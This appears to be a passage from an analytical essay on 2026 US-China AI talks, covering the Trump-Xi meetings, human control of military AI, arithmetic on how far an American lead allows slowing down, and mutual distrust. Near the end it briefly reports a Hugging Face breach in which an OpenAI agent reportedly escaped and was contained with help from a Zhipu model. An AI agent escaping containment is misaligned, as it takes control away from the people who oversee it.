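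American officials call the same talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term. The difference is probably only stylistic, but a reader who took the term literally could interpret an agreement to report "SI incidents" more narrowly.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, and accounts of that meeting differ more. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control,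 but doesn't mention a military agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. He had also resisted curbs in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

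### Where agreement stops

The record suggests that the two governments agree when both fear an accident and neither has to give up an advantage. The table shows how well the main proposals fit this pattern.

| Proposal | What a government would give up | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Very little | Agreed in 2024 |
| Channel for AI incidents | Some secrecy after an accident | Agreed in principle |
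| Humans take part in major military decisions | Perhaps some speed in battle | Agreed, according to Bessent |
| Only humans start cyberattacks on nuclear command systems | A faster way to attack | Neither has endorsed it |
| Shared definition of human control | Freedom to interpret the term | Neither has endorsed it |
| Limit on the speed of AI development | The American lead, or China's chance to catch up | Absent from both governments' accounts |

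Bessent himself gave much the same explanation. He said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview insisted that American labs keep their lead.

But the table also fits a less hopeful explanation, that the governments agree to things nobody can check. No inspector can see whether software in the other country's chain of command advises a general or effectively decides for him. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considered the 2024 principle an important point of convergence, yet saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the September measures have no means of verification or enforcement, would not restrain AI innovation and are not arms control. She prefers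 to judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

If fear of accidents is the real motive, both governments should be willing to make some concessions for a safeguard that works, such as a common definition of human control or a channel with staff authorised to answer it. If they only want a reassuring statement, they will stop once they have one. So far the evidence slightly favours the second explanation, because neither government has adopted Sisson's rule, which addresses an accident that both say they fear. But she published it only in September, and governments rarely move that fast.

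### How far a lead allows a country to slow down

American officials can argue that if limits on the speed of development slow the United States by more than its lead, China will pass it. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Bessent calls the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are eight months ahead and Chinese companies keep going at full speed. If the Americans stop, China catches up in eight months. If they continue at half speed, China catches up in 16 months, but the Americans have still delayed their progress by only eight. However they spread the slowdown, they can gain only eight months for safety work before they lose the lead, which is less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

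The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their pace while American ones slowed. Chinese companies might slow too if they learn a good deal from the systems that American companies release. The arithmetic also assumes that falling behind China would be nearly as bad as a disaster, which Armstrong and colleagues call high "enmity". A government that took seriously the forecast in the scientists' statements might prefer a tie with China to a higher risk of losing control.

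If the lead does set the limit, Washington can gain more time by persuading China to slow down too, or by lengthening the lead. It has mostly tried to lengthen the lead, by restricting the sale of advanced chips to China.

### How each side hears the other

Chinese officials discuss the danger more readily than American officials do, but they don't offer to slow down either. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control. Three months later, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. In July, the chair's statement at China's World AI Conference promoted open-source development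 and the use of AI in industries and households (Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026)).

Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, he may partly mean the Party's control.

American delegates have shown less interest in shared warnings at the United Nations. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States sent working-level officials to a UN session on AI governance, where they stressed adoption and economic growth. In the written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put expanding countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

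Each side also has reasons to distrust the other's warnings. In July, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). European chemical producers had suspected DuPont of similar motives when it warned about CFCs. The way the talks are organised may add to the suspicion. In May, scholars at Fudan University observed that the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating the talks, and expected the agenda to lean towards trade and export controls.

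Tsinghua CISS has suggested starting with the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, who threaten both countries. In a Chinese-language text, it proposes that the two governments agree on which infrastructure to protect and draw up a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities. It also points to the July breach at Hugging Face, where an open-source model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI reportedly helped to contain an escaped OpenAI agent. R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Track II dialogue, has also described AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats as shared concerns (Brookings' *From Geneva*).

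Tsinghua CISS considers the main obstacles political rather than technical, and advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions before the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. An American official could defend the new restrictions on safety grounds, because a longer lead gives American companies more time to slow down. But China's official position is that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and this defence would sound like such a pretext to Chinese officials.
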